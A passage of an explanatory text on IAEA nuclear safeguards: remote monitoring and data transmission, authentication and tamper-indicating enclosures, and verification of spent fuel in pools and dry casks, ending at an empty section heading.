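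The IAEA developed the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) in 2015. It uses pressure and temperature sensors and calculates uranium enrichment in real time. According to the IAEA's 2016 article on its monitoring equipment, the monitor's boxes and the tubing between them are sealed, and a special paint reveals attempts to tamper with them. Inspectors first used it at Natanz in Iran in January 2016. The agency planned to introduce it gradually in other countries and expected to take fewer samples as a result.

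| | CEMO | OLEM |
|---|---|---|
| How it measures the gas | X-rays through the pipe | Pressure and temperature sensors |
| Result | Low-enriched: confirmed or not confirmed | Enrichment level |
| Can detect | Highly enriched uranium in the monitored pipe | Any significant change in enrichment in the monitored pipe |
| Cannot detect | A change from, say, 3% to 5% | The total amount of uranium produced |
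| Blind to | Other pipes and other plants | Other pipes and other plants |

OLEM's enrichment reading does not give the flow rate. The reading could stay at 4% for a year whether the plant produced one tonne or ten, so inspectors also need to weigh the cylinders that the plant fills. In the year to June 2025, the United States handed over an unattended system that would measure both the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder.

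Solid uranium deposits on the inside of the pipe also cause errors, because the detector cannot distinguish them from uranium in the gas. If deposits produce a tenth of the counts and nobody corrects for them, a true enrichment of 4.5% will read as 5%. More seriously, an operator could withdraw highly enriched gas through a pipe that has no monitor. Inspectors have to look for such pipes through design information verification.

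### From the sensor to Vienna

A sensor's readings go first to a data acquisition module and then to an industrial computer, which stores them on site. The module and computer sit in a tamper-indicating cabinet with a battery supply for short power cuts. If the state permits it, the equipment encrypts the data and sends a copy to Vienna or a regional office. The connection can be a telephone line, broadband, a mobile network or a satellite. Three antennas at the agency's headquarters give its satellite network worldwide coverage.

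Since 2007, a dedicated data centre in Vienna has received the transmissions. Every night it retrieves state-of-health data, which are messages from the equipment about its working condition, such as warnings of a failing power supply or a nearly full disk. Software also checks that data are authentic and compares radiation readings with set thresholds. By 2025 the agency had changed the system to collect data directly from individual cameras and radiation sensors where possible.

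Without the nightly check, a sensor failure could go unnoticed until the next inspection. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a detector is equally likely to fail on any of them, a failed detector will have been dead for an average of 45 days when they find it. With a nightly check, technicians know by the next morning, and even if they need ten days to reach the site, the gap is about 11 days. They can also fix some faults remotely from Vienna. The agency tests each new system for at least 90 days before installing it, so that parts likely to fail early do so at headquarters.

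A more modest benefit of remote transmission is that headquarters staff can now check which equipment is installed at a connected site, so inspectors do not have to inventory it by hand.

### How far transmission has spread

The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997, but expanded it slowly at first. Six systems sent data in 1999 and 45 in 2003. The number rose to 123 by 2005 and 233 in 2010, when 140 were surveillance systems and 93 were radiation monitoring systems. The agency had about 400 surveillance systems at the time, so roughly two thirds still did not transmit data. According to its handbook, the total could conceivably double within five years.

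It is hard to establish whether it did, because the agency later counted facilities rather than systems, and a single facility may have several systems. The IAEA's brochure *IAEA Safeguards: Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* reports 137 remotely monitored facilities in 2018. That was about a tenth of the 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards that year, though many of the rest held so little material that permanent equipment would have been pointless.

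### Does transmission replace presence?

With remote transmission, inspectors do not have to visit a facility just to collect a disk, and they can examine the data in an office instead of a radiation area. The handbook gives cost-effectiveness as a prime justification, mostly through fewer and shorter inspections. But it describes the savings as difficult to quantify accurately, because transmission has become part of wider safeguards approaches and nobody can isolate its effect.

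The IAEA's totals do not show how much work remote transmission has saved. In 2018 its staff carried out 3,011 verification activities in the field, which took 13,612 days, or about four and a half days each. In 2024 the agency again reported more than 3,000, so remote transmission has clearly not eliminated field inspections. It may still have saved a good deal of work, because the amount of material under safeguards grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018 and the budget did not keep pace. The number of visits might have risen without transmission, but this is a guess rather than a measured saving.

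Some of an inspector's work can't be done remotely, such as examining the wall behind a radiation sensor for a new hole, taking a sample, or noticing that a stack of steel plates now shields the sensor from the fuel. A remote reviewer might see the signal weaken, but someone has to visit the site to find out why. Whitlock lists shielded detectors and blocked cameras among the accidents that the agency must follow up.

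The better argument for remote transmission is that it lets inspectors choose visit dates at random. One portable neutron detector stores data for about eight weeks, so without a link inspectors have to visit within that time, and an operator who knows this can plan around it.

Suppose that removing fuel and hiding the evidence takes ten days. If inspectors come on a known date every 90 days, the operator can start the day after they leave and run no risk of meeting them. If they come unannounced, with a 1 in 90 chance on any given day, the chance that they arrive during those ten days is

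1 − (89/90)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A state might not accept even an 11% risk of exposure, and the average number of visits is the same. A long notice period would remove much of the advantage, since the operator could use the time to hide evidence. The model comprehensive agreement allows the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without notice. The agency's 2025 report names advanced technology and better randomisation together as the key to effective and efficient safeguards.

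Remote transmission also moves work from inspectors to other people. If reviewers spent ten minutes a day on each of the 233 systems connected in 2010, they would need almost 39 hours a day, or about five full-time staff. Technicians have to run the data centre and travel to deal with faults that they would otherwise have discovered later. Automation can reduce the reviewers' work. The agency and the European Commission have developed software to analyse monitoring data, and the agency authorised this software for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

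In 2011 a data link typically cost about as much per month as a home internet connection. The equipment is the larger expense. By mid-2025 the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment and software on its register, including laboratory and office equipment as well as monitors. These items had cost more than €259 million. The department expects that, from the late 2020s, replacements will cost more than states have contributed in the past.

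For this reason, transmission is not worth the cost everywhere. In 2011 the agency decided to carry out a cost–benefit analysis before each new installation. It doubted that transmission was worthwhile at ordinary light-water reactors in countries with an additional protocol, where it already needed fewer inspections. It recently approved routine transmission from light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates, so either its view has softened or the costs have fallen. The agency is also adding equipment at CANDU reactors and their dry stores in Canada, and in 2025 the two sides were still discussing who would pay for some of it.

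Whitlock points out that brackets, cable conduits and holes through walls are minor changes while a plant is being designed but expensive to retrofit once the concrete has been poured.

### Why states restrict transmission

The agency can transmit data only where the state allows it. Of the possible objections, its handbook addresses confidentiality most directly. Images and radiation readings can reveal how a plant works, and a core discharge monitor records a reactor's power from hour to hour, which might interest a competitor in the electricity market. Live data are also more sensitive than data an inspector collects on a disk three months later, because they reveal what the plant is doing now, which may concern a state that fears attack.

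Encryption protects the data from outsiders, but it also prevents the state from seeing what is leaving its territory. The agency can share some data with the national authority if the head of its safeguards department approves each case. In 2009 it introduced a system that releases the agency's data automatically, but only after the operator or authority has submitted its declaration. Otherwise, an operator could look at the monitor's record first and write a declaration to match it.

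Operators may also worry that a permanent connection gives hackers a way into the plant. The agency can use a satellite link that it controls from end to end, with no connection to the operator's network. If it shares the operator's connection, its traffic can be kept separate from the operator's.

A state can also ask that less information leave the site. CEMO, for example, sends health messages and alarms but no enrichment figures. This protects the operator's secrets, but inspectors cannot look for a gradual change that never sets off the alarm. None of these measures helps if a state objects to foreign monitoring as such. The agency then has to rely on more visits and on equipment that stores its data on site.

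### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya

In March 2022, after Russian forces had occupied both sites, the agency stopped receiving safeguards data from Chornobyl and then from the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Headquarters could no longer see what its equipment was recording, although the equipment may still have been working.

Suppose a system can store 90 days of data and its link fails for 30. When the link returns, the equipment can send the backlog, so the record has no gap and inspectors can check whether anything moved. However, nobody in Vienna could have noticed a removal during those 30 days. If the link fails for 120 days and nobody can reach the site to change the disk, 30 days of data are permanently lost. A power failure or a damaged sensor would also cause a permanent loss of data, even if the disk still had space.

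| What failed | Record of the period | What inspectors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Link, for less time than the storage lasts | Complete, but late | Review the stored data |
| Link, for longer than the storage lasts | Partly missing | Review what remains; check the material if nothing else covers the gap |
| Power or sensor | Missing from the moment of failure | Use other cameras, monitors and seals, or measure again |

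Power loss has been a persistent threat at Zaporizhzhya. According to the IAEA (2025), the plant lost all off-site power on 4 July 2025, for the ninth time since the start of the war, and diesel generators supplied it for almost four hours. The safeguards equipment has batteries, so an interruption of that length need not affect the record, but a blackout of several days could.

Data can be delivered by hand when online transmission fails. In August 2025, the plant's environmental radiation monitoring stations, which serve public safety rather than safeguards, still could not send their readings online to Ukraine's nuclear regulator. The agency's team at the plant instead received the data by hand several times a week, and the agency published them.

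It is unclear how much stored safeguards data the agency recovered after each interruption. However, the agency said in its 2025 report that surveillance, unattended monitors and remote data collection played "a vital role" in maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors' access was affected, particularly in Ukraine. This is the agency's judgement of its own equipment, but it is hard to see what else could have maintained that continuity at a plant near the front line.

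Safeguards in Ukraine have since come to depend more on remote transmission. By mid-2025 the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine power plants had resumed sending spent fuel to a central store at Chornobyl, after a suspension that began in 2022. Safeguards at the store rely on unattended monitors with remote transmission. The agency is preparing a similar system for the building that encloses Chornobyl's damaged reactor, and expected to finish installing the supporting infrastructure in 2026.

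## How equipment and data are authenticated

Before inspectors can rely on safeguards equipment, they must authenticate it by establishing that it is genuine and unaltered, and that the data they receive came from it and have not been changed. Authentication is necessary because a camera may spend years in a building run by the party it monitors, whose staff can reach it at any hour. The plant usually supplies the electricity, may supply the network, and sometimes owns the instrument.

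In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) describe the opponent that designers plan for as a state that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. The state can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and it can make an exact replacement for any enclosure it damages. States that share equipment with the IAEA often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that, in many cases, such trust would let the state alter the equipment or the data, so the agency's conclusions would no longer be independent.

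Authentication also benefits honest operators. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) point out in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* that an error in unauthenticated data could put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diversion.

### Custody from factory to site

An opponent who alters a camera before installation does not have to break into it later. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (2017), Haddal, DeLand and colleagues looked for opportunities to tamper with a device at each stage of its life, from setting requirements to disposal. Most owners control access to their equipment once it is in use, but safeguards equipment is installed in the operator's building. Buying it is also risky because the market is so small that a supplier can tell who the customer is.

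Someone could swap parts in the equipment while it waits at customs. Haddal and colleagues suggest collecting equipment directly from the manufacturer and checking it for parts that are not in the design. For software, staff can compute a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the developer's. If they downloaded the software, they should get the developer's hash by post or telephone, because anyone who could replace the program on a website could also replace a hash published beside it.

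An altered device might pass every test and work incorrectly only after installation, so its manufacturer also matters. When the agency bought its NGSS cameras, independent third parties assessed the suppliers, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*.

Tolk and colleagues require a sealed enclosure whenever unauthorised people might reach the equipment, including during shipment and storage. An ordinary locked cabinet is not enough, since someone might open it without leaving a trace. Each system also needs a plan for re-establishing its authenticity after a possible breach.

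### Enclosures that show tampering

A tamper-indicating enclosure shows signs of entry anywhere in its shell, including places that a seal on the door does not cover. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey*, describe many types, including these:

| Enclosure | Sign of entry | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anodised aluminium housing | A cut exposes bare metal under the oxide layer | Inspectors have to see the whole surface |
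| Powder-painted cabinet | Repairs to the paint are easier to see | Ordinary work also causes scratches |
| Ceramic or glass body | It breaks into pieces that are hard to reassemble | Accidents can break it |
| Conductive fabric around a container | Its electrical resistance changes | It needs power |
| Light or pressure sensor inside | Light gets in, or the pressure changes | An intruder may be able to restore the original conditions, so the sensor needs a log that nobody can erase |
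| Ordinary metal container, checked with eddy currents | Cutting or rewelding changes its electrical and magnetic properties | Inspectors need a reading device and a reference measurement |

Eddy currents are useful for containers that belong to the plant, because inspectors are often not allowed to modify or coat them. Smartt and Gastelum warn that new technologies could help attackers. They also say that researchers have studied enclosures less than seals.

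Enclosures without electronics are cheap, but someone has to examine them. Tolk and colleagues call for systematic and random checks of every tamper-indicating surface. Some checks require scaffolding, and every visit requires a plant employee as an escort.

Cables that carry unprotected data need tamper-indicating conduit as well. At one facility, the builders left it out, and several hundred metres had to go in later, along with sealed junction boxes. If the conduit was 300 m long and 5 cm across, its surface was

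π × 0.05 m × 300 m ≈ 47 m²

and inspectors would have to check all of it. If the electronics that digitised and signed the data had been 1 m from the sensor, inspectors would have had only 0.16 m² of conduit to check.

### Erasing the keys

An intruder who reaches a camera's electronics might be able to delete a recorded alarm. The NGSS camera, like the EOSS electronic seal, therefore erases its secret signing keys when someone breaches it. Even if the intruder rebuilt the housing perfectly, they could not restore the keys, and inspectors would notice that the camera could no longer produce valid signatures.

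In the NGSS camera, a master key encrypts all the other private keys, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012). Erasing the master key alone would make the others unreadable. The IAEA's 2016 article says that the mechanism protects the optical sensor as well as the electronics and keys. Otherwise, an intruder could insert a false picture between the sensor and the electronics that sign it.

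Tolk and colleagues suggest that, with good enough active protection, inspectors may need to examine the outer surfaces only when something looks wrong. This would reduce visits, but if a fault caused a false alarm and erased the keys, the camera would provide no further evidence until someone replaced or reset it. Inspectors could still verify the earlier images.

### How a camera signs an image

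Suppose the camera at the plutonium store's door takes picture number 4,118 at 10:05 on 14 March. Signing and checking it takes five steps, in roughly the order the NGSS uses:

1. Before installation, the camera receives two mathematically related keys. The private key stays inside the camera, while anyone may know the public key. The inspectorate issues a certificate stating that this public key belongs to this camera.
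2. The camera attaches the time and number to the picture and computes a hash of all three.
3. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
4. It encrypts the picture and signature and stores them.
5. Months later, the inspector's software decrypts the picture, computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows why the private key is necessary. Let the public key be the numbers 3 and 33, the private key 7, and the hash of the picture 4. The camera raises the hash to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

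4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The signature is 16. To check it, the inspector raises it to the power of 3:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

This matches the hash. If someone altered the picture and its hash became 5, the signature would still give 4, and the check would fail. To sign the altered picture, a forger would need the private key. Anyone can work out the 7 from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The NGSS signs images with a different formula, DSA, which also uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking.

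The number and time protect against other kinds of cheating. If an operator deleted picture 4,118, the sequence would jump from 4,117 to 4,119. If the operator submitted yesterday's picture of the undisturbed store as today's, the signature would be valid but the date would be wrong.

Time stamps require a trustworthy clock, since an operator who could set the camera's clock could pass off a later picture as the one from 10:05. Commands to the equipment also need authentication, because they can change the time, the interval between pictures or the software. A user needs both a certificate and a password to command the NGSS camera.

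Signed data can travel over unprotected cables. At one or more sites, they cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers. The host could delete the data but could not alter them without detection.

Cryptographic algorithms can become less secure over time, and safeguards equipment can take years to reach the field. In 2012, the NGSS camera supported SHA-1, an older hash function, as an option for its communications. By 2017, Haddal and colleagues advised against using SHA-1 to check software, because researchers had produced two different files with the same hash. That attack does not by itself break the camera's communications, but it shows why designers need to be able to replace an algorithm during a device's life.

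### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows which camera produced a picture and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot rule out that someone held a photograph in front of the lens. Radiation detectors have the same weakness. Tolk and Zendel note that someone could place shielding or an extra source near a detector, and the detector would still sign the misleading reading.

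Inspectors can compare the camera's images with data from an independent sensor. Suppose a neutron counter beside the door records a sharp rise at 10:05, while the images show an empty doorway. The contradiction gives inspectors a reason to investigate, even though both records have valid signatures. To avoid such a contradiction, the operator would have to deceive both devices at the same time.

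The comparison depends on the clocks agreeing. If one clock gains two seconds a day, it will be three minutes fast after 90 days. If pictures are taken every five minutes, an error of that size can cause a radiation reading to be matched with the wrong picture. The agency can synchronise sensors remotely.

Connecting two sensors can also reveal information to the operator. For example, an operator who can observe the signal a radiation monitor sends to trigger a camera may learn how sensitive the monitor is. Tolk and Zendel therefore want designers to disguise the signal.

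### Encryption and confidentiality

Signing does not hide data, so equipment also encrypts anything the state wants to keep confidential. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, states have a right to know what kind of information leaves their territory and to have it encrypted. The model additional protocol requires the IAEA to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

The agency also has reasons to withhold readings from the operator. An operator who knew that an instrument read 1% high could remove 1% of the plutonium from each container, and the readings would still roughly match the declared amounts.

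State-of-health data can be just as sensitive, since a message about a failed backup battery shows when the equipment is vulnerable. The agency may need to keep that message secret only until a technician makes the repair. Tolk and Zendel treat any unencrypted data that leave a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared with the operator.

### Joint-use equipment

Operators often need the same measurements as inspectors. The model comprehensive agreement requires the agency to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. At a large automated plant, sharing equipment can save money, reduce radiation exposure and provide data that the agency could not get with its own instruments.

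A shared device is harder to keep independent, because the operator knows its exact performance and may see its data. The head of the agency's safeguards department must approve each arrangement. The agency checks and seals the equipment, and the operator may then open it only with an inspector present. Agency staff maintain the critical parts, and the agency must approve software changes.

If a shared scale fails on a Friday evening, the operator may have to stop work until the agency can send someone. The operator may also have to submit a declaration before seeing some of the data, and may never receive the rest. Tolk and colleagues advise against joint use if such delays would seriously disrupt the plant.

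Alternatively, inspectors can leave the operator's instrument alone and copy its data. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), a device that connects to the signal cable as close to the sensor as possible. EDAS sends inspectors a protected copy of every byte while the original continues to the operator.

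According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, inspectors must be confident that the copy is true and complete before they accept such a device, and the operator must be confident that the connection does not create an unacceptable risk to the plant. In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report an extended trial with Euratom at the Springfields fuel factory in the United Kingdom. They see the system as a complement to inspectors' own instruments. This seems right, because if a scale has been rigged, an exact copy of its reading will also be wrong.

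### Certification and authentication

The host must check that a device reveals no secrets, and the inspector must check that its results are correct. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Both are easier if the design is simple and both sides can examine the hardware and software.

The conflict arises over who handles the device last. The inspector cannot rule out a change that falsifies the results if the host examines the device alone, and the host cannot rule out a hidden transmitter if the inspector has it last. The problem is most acute in arms control, where the object being measured may be part of a warhead. A device that has measured a secret object may hold secret data, so the host may never let it leave. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) gives guidance for equipment that would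 verify the dismantling and storage of nuclear weapons.

Random selection can help. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for use and two others to take away and dismantle. These two have never measured anything secret, so the host can let them go. If the host has altered *k* of the ten, the chance that an altered device goes into use and the two dismantled ones are both genuine is

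(*k*/10) × (10 − *k*)/9 × (9 − *k*)/8

| Altered devices | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that an altered one goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 53% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 78% | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best choice is to alter three devices, which succeeds about one time in six and is exposed more than half the time. These figures assume that dismantling a device reveals any alteration. The selected device must also stay under joint control, because either side could alter it if left alone with it for one night. If the inspector supplies the devices, the host can use the same method to look for hidden transmitters.

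Designers can also divide a device so that each side needs to trust only part of it, as with the sealed core of the NGSS camera. When the object being measured is secret, they can confine the detailed measurement to a closed section that outputs only a yes or no.

The less information a device releases, the less evidence the inspector has for checking that it works properly. A green light looks the same whether the measurement was correct or someone wired the light to stay on. The inspector can test the device with objects that are not secret, including some that should fail. This would expose a light that is always green, but not a hidden function that detects the tests and gives correct results only during them.

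### Vulnerability assessment and authorisation

Before the agency authorises equipment, specialists look for ways to defeat it. In 2008, the agency required either a review by its own experts or an assessment by an outside party. Haddal and colleagues describe a stricter separation, in which one member state's support programme develops the device and another's reviews it. For joint-use equipment, a further assessment covers the particular arrangement. Independent tests have found many commercial seals weak, so a manufacturer's assurances cannot replace these reviews.

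Authorisation also covers reliability, ease of use, documentation and training. Prototypes undergo trials in working facilities, where operators can raise objections. Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004) describe the qualification criteria for the EOSS seal, which include resistance to heat, humidity, vibration, shock, drops and electromagnetic interference. These criteria cover normal use rather than tampering.

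If assessors find a serious flaw only in the finished design, the developers may have to start again or abandon the device. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes an approach in which assessors work with the designers from the earliest possible stage. The General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested this approach in 1998, and the agency's VOID-3 adhesive seal came from it.

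Early assessment has disadvantages too, and the laboratory lists higher costs and a longer time to deployment among them. It saves money only if it prevents enough expensive failures. Suppose early assessors cost €100,000 and find every serious flaw while it costs €50,000 to fix. Fixing the same flaw in a finished design costs €1 million. If the probability of a serious flaw is *p*, early assessment is cheaper when

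100,000 + 50,000*p* < 1,000,000*p*

or when *p* is above about 10.5%. For a new seal that has to withstand attack by a state, the real risk is probably higher.

The final review of a seal should be done by a team that did not help design it, because assessors who did would be judging their own work. Even then, a favourable result means only that the team found no serious flaw in the time it had, whereas a state may have years to study a copy. Modifications can also introduce new flaws, and Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after each one, before the equipment goes into use.

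## Spent fuel in pools and dry casks

Most of the world's plutonium is inside spent reactor fuel, according to *Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel in Sealed Dry Storage Casks* (Durham, Poulson and colleagues, 2018). In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the fuel comes in assemblies about 4 m long and 21 cm square, each containing 450 to 500 kg of uranium. By the time the operator removes an assembly, about 1% of the uranium has become plutonium, which gives 4 to 5 kg. Two assemblies therefore hold a significant quantity, although a diverter would have to separate the plutonium chemically.

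After several years in a pool, the fuel usually goes into dry casks, heavily shielded containers that typically hold 20 to 30 assemblies. A cask with 24 assemblies contains between

24 × 4 kg = 96 kg and 24 × 5 kg = 120 kg

of plutonium, or 12 to 15 significant quantities.

Spent fuel is well suited to C/S. Assemblies are separate items with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without measurement error. Each weighs more than half a tonne, so moving one takes a crane. An unshielded person standing beside a recently discharged assembly would receive a fatal dose within minutes, so the operator has to keep it under several metres of water or inside a cask that weighs around 100 tonnes. Few cranes can lift such a cask and few doors are wide enough for it, so a handful of cameras and seals can cover every practical route out.

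### From the reactor to the pool

A new fuel assembly spends several years in the reactor. While the reactor runs, a bolted lid closes the vessel, and inspectors can seal the slabs above it or the gate to the pool. The seals stay on until the operator opens the reactor to refuel. A machine then lifts the assembly out under water and carries it through a canal to a rack in the pool, in view of the agency's cameras.

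Inspectors count the assemblies from a bridge across the pool. The count alone is weak evidence, because an assembly without fuel can look much like a real one from above. Inspectors therefore look for Cherenkov light, a faint blue and ultraviolet glow in the water around spent fuel. Gamma rays from the fuel knock electrons out of atoms in the water, and some of these electrons emit the glow because they travel faster than light does in water.

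Light travels through water at about 75% of its speed in a vacuum. An electron reaches that speed at an energy of about 0.26 million electronvolts (MeV). Caesium-137, the main source of gamma rays in fuel that has cooled for a few years, emits gamma rays of 0.66 MeV, each of which can give an electron up to 0.48 MeV. Half of the caesium-137 remains after 30 years, so the fuel glows for decades, growing fainter over time.

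Inspectors usually use a hand-held image intensifier that filters out most visible light, so the lamps above the pool can stay on. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, the operator drives the bridge slowly along a row while one inspector looks straight down and calls out each item as spent fuel, an empty space or something else. A second inspector compares the calls with the declaration. A more sensitive digital version records images and works on fuel that has cooled for a long time or spent little time in the reactor. The IAEA has also tried to automate the task. A competition in 2019 led to a floating robot with a viewing device, and in 2022 the agency announced the robot's first successful field test.

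If the water is cloudy or the glow too weak, inspectors can lower a gamma detector over the assembly and look for caesium-137. They compare the reading with one from the gap beside the assembly to check that the gamma rays do not come from its neighbours. A similar detector, brought up to the item from the side, can expose a radioactive dummy, because steel parts that have been in a reactor contain cobalt-60 but no caesium-137.

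### Missing assemblies and missing rods

The agency calls a missing item a gross defect and an item missing only part of its declared material a partial defect. An operator could create a partial defect by replacing some fuel rods with steel ones. A common type of assembly has 264 rods, each with about 17 g of plutonium. Removing half the rods from each of four assemblies would yield about 9 kg of plutonium, more than a significant quantity, without changing the number of items in the pool. All four assemblies would still glow, because the remaining rods also light up the water around the steel ones.

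A fork detector provides more information than the glow. The crane lifts an assembly between the two arms of the fork, which measure its neutrons and gamma rays. The neutrons come mostly from curium, which forms only after a uranium nucleus has captured several neutrons, so their count indicates how long the fuel was in the reactor. Inspectors compare both readings with the declared history. If half the rods were steel, both readings would be much too low. A few missing rods would be harder to detect, especially in the middle of the assembly, because the outer rods absorb most of the gamma rays from there. The handbook classes the fork as a test for gross defects. Passive gamma emission tomography, a newer technique, can image individual rods.

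Inspectors cannot measure every assembly in a pool with the fork detector, because the crane has to move each one. At ten minutes per measurement, measuring 1,000 assemblies would take almost 170 hours, while measuring 24 assemblies being loaded into a cask would take four hours.

Between inspections, cameras cover the pool, the loading area and the exits. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, for example from 25,920 in 90 days to about 1,300. Inspectors can also seal fuel that the operator does not expect to move. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers tried more direct methods. The agency worked on a laser system that scanned a layer just above the water to detect anything that broke the surface. The Joint Research Centre and Sandia each built ultrasonic seals for individual assemblies and tested them successfully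 at the Kahl reactor in Germany.

### Loading a cask

The measurement made just before a dry cask is closed may be the last direct one for decades, and seals applied afterward cannot reveal an error in it. Inspectors should therefore use the most demanding test available, preferably one that can detect partial defects.

The crew lowers the cask into a deep part of the pool. Inspectors check that the cask is empty, then read the number on each assembly with an underwater camera, confirm by measurement that the assembly contains spent fuel, and record which slot it goes into. A surveillance camera has to cover the time from measurement until the cask is closed, since the operator could otherwise return a measured assembly to the rack and load a dummy.

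Once the lid is on, the crew lifts the cask out of the pool, drains and dries it, and bolts or welds it shut, which can take days. Inspectors cannot attach the final seals until this work is finished, so they rely on cameras or temporary seals. They also have to make sure the operator does not swap the cask for an identical one on the way to the store.

A gap in the record is much easier to fix if inspectors find it early. Suppose the pool camera fails for one night after the measurements. If the inspectors notice while the cask is still open, they can repeat the 24 measurements in four hours, but a month later someone would have to bring the cask back and open it. It would make sense to review the images before the crew closes the lid.

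### Casks, canisters and silos

Inspectors apply dual C/S to dry stores, and the choice of devices depends on how the container closes.

| Store | Construction | How a diverter might get in | Possible independent devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted metal cask | Thick metal body with bolted lids | Undo the bolts | Metal or fibre-optic seal on the lid, with a camera over the store |
| Welded canister | Thin steel canister inside a concrete shield with its own lid | Lift the whole canister out of the shield, or cut the weld | Seal on the lid of the shield, with a camera |
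| Concrete silo | Steel baskets of fuel under a heavy plug | Remove the plug and lift out the baskets | Two different types of seal across the plug |

The weld on a canister is strong containment, and a laser scan can show whether anyone has cut and repaired it. But the weld would remain intact if someone removed the whole canister, so the concrete shield needs a seal too.

Silos are common at CANDU plants. One design holds nine baskets of 60 bundles each, or 540 in total. At 75 g of plutonium per bundle, the silo contains about 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The operator brings the baskets from the pool one at a time in a shielded flask and lowers each into the silo from the top.

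Inspectors can confirm that each flask contains fuel by using a silo entry monitor, an unattended gamma detector near the path of the basket. The signal rises as a basket leaves the flask and falls as the basket drops behind the concrete. If the operator declares nine baskets, there should be nine peaks. A much weaker peak might mean that a basket is only partly full. A tenth peak could mean that a basket has come out again, and a second detector further down would show which way it moved. Without such a monitor, an inspector might have to attend every transfer.

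### When the seals on a cask fail

Many casks stand outdoors, where their seals can corrode, and staff can damage the seals while handling a cask. If a seal fails and no other device was monitoring the cask, inspectors no longer know whether the fuel is still there. Durham and colleagues explain that the cask then has to go back to a pool, where the crew can open it safely for inspectors to measure the fuel again. This is expensive and disrupts the plant. If the operator has already demolished the reactor and its pool, there may be nowhere nearby to open the cask.

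Reopening a cask also exposes the crew to radiation. The dose rate at the surface of the cask that Durham and colleagues studied was about 0.2 millisieverts an hour, half from neutrons and half from gamma rays. If reopening took 200 person-hours at an average of a quarter of that rate, the crew would receive a combined dose of 10 millisieverts. If setting up detectors outside the cask took 20 person-hours at the same average rate, the combined dose would be 1 millisievert.

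Spent fuel is difficult to measure from outside a dry cask because the shielding stops most of the radiation. A measurement also shows the contents only at the time it is made, so inspectors should attach new seals before they start measuring.

### Radiation fingerprints

For some dry stores, inspectors can compare the radiation with an earlier measurement. The handbook describes a system in which a motor raises a small gamma detector through a tube inside the cask, alongside the fuel, to record a profile of the radiation at each height. If this profile matches the original after correction for radioactive decay, the fuel is probably still there and undisturbed. Another detector can record a neutron profile.

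Over ten years, decay reduces an unopened cask's gamma emission from caesium-137 to about 79% of its initial level, and its neutron emission from curium-244 to about 68%. Removing one of 24 assemblies takes away only about 4% of the fuel. To detect the removal in the total signal, inspectors would need to correct for decay with an error well below 4%.

Verifying the fuel from outside a thick-walled cask is harder, because most of the radiation that escapes has scattered on the way and no longer shows where it came from. Durham and colleagues cite earlier work in which such measurements could show that a cask held radioactive material but not whether individual assemblies were missing. The background radiation also changes when the cask moves from the reactor to a store full of other casks. Fingerprints require an earlier measurement and the operator's data on the fuel, so they cannot be used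 for a cask that nobody measured before the seals failed.

Neutrinos pass through any shielding, so measuring them does not require a fingerprint. *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) reports a measurement at the Chooz reactors in France, where the fuel was in the reactor cores and nearby pools rather than in a cask. For casks, Durham and colleagues estimate that detectors of around 10 tonnes would need about a year of counting, which is too slow for the three-month timeliness goal.

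### How muon imaging works

Muons are charged particles, similar to electrons but about 200 times heavier, that form when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere. About 10,000 a minute cross each square metre of ground. Many have enough energy to pass through a loaded cask, and dense, heavy elements such as uranium deflect them more than steel or concrete. Detectors on opposite sides of the cask record the path of each muon before and after. The typical deflection, in radians, is

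σ = (13.6 MeV / β*cp*) × √(*L*/*X*₀)

where β*c* is the muon's speed, *p* its momentum, and *L*/*X*₀ the thickness of the material in radiation lengths. A radiation length is about 1.8 cm in steel and 0.6 cm in uranium dioxide.

Take a muon with an energy of 4,000 MeV, roughly the average, that crosses a row of six assemblies. The steel walls add up to about 28 radiation lengths and each assembly to about 11, which gives 94. Ignoring the energy that the muon loses on the way, the typical deflection is

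(13.6 / 4,000) × √94 ≈ 0.033 radians, or 1.9°

The muon scattering angle is about 1.8° with one assembly missing, 6% less than for a full cask, and 1.0° with no fuel. An empty cask is therefore easy to recognise, but detecting a single missing assembly takes many muons. Software can also use absorption, by calculating the fraction of muons that do not come out along each line.

### Tests on real casks

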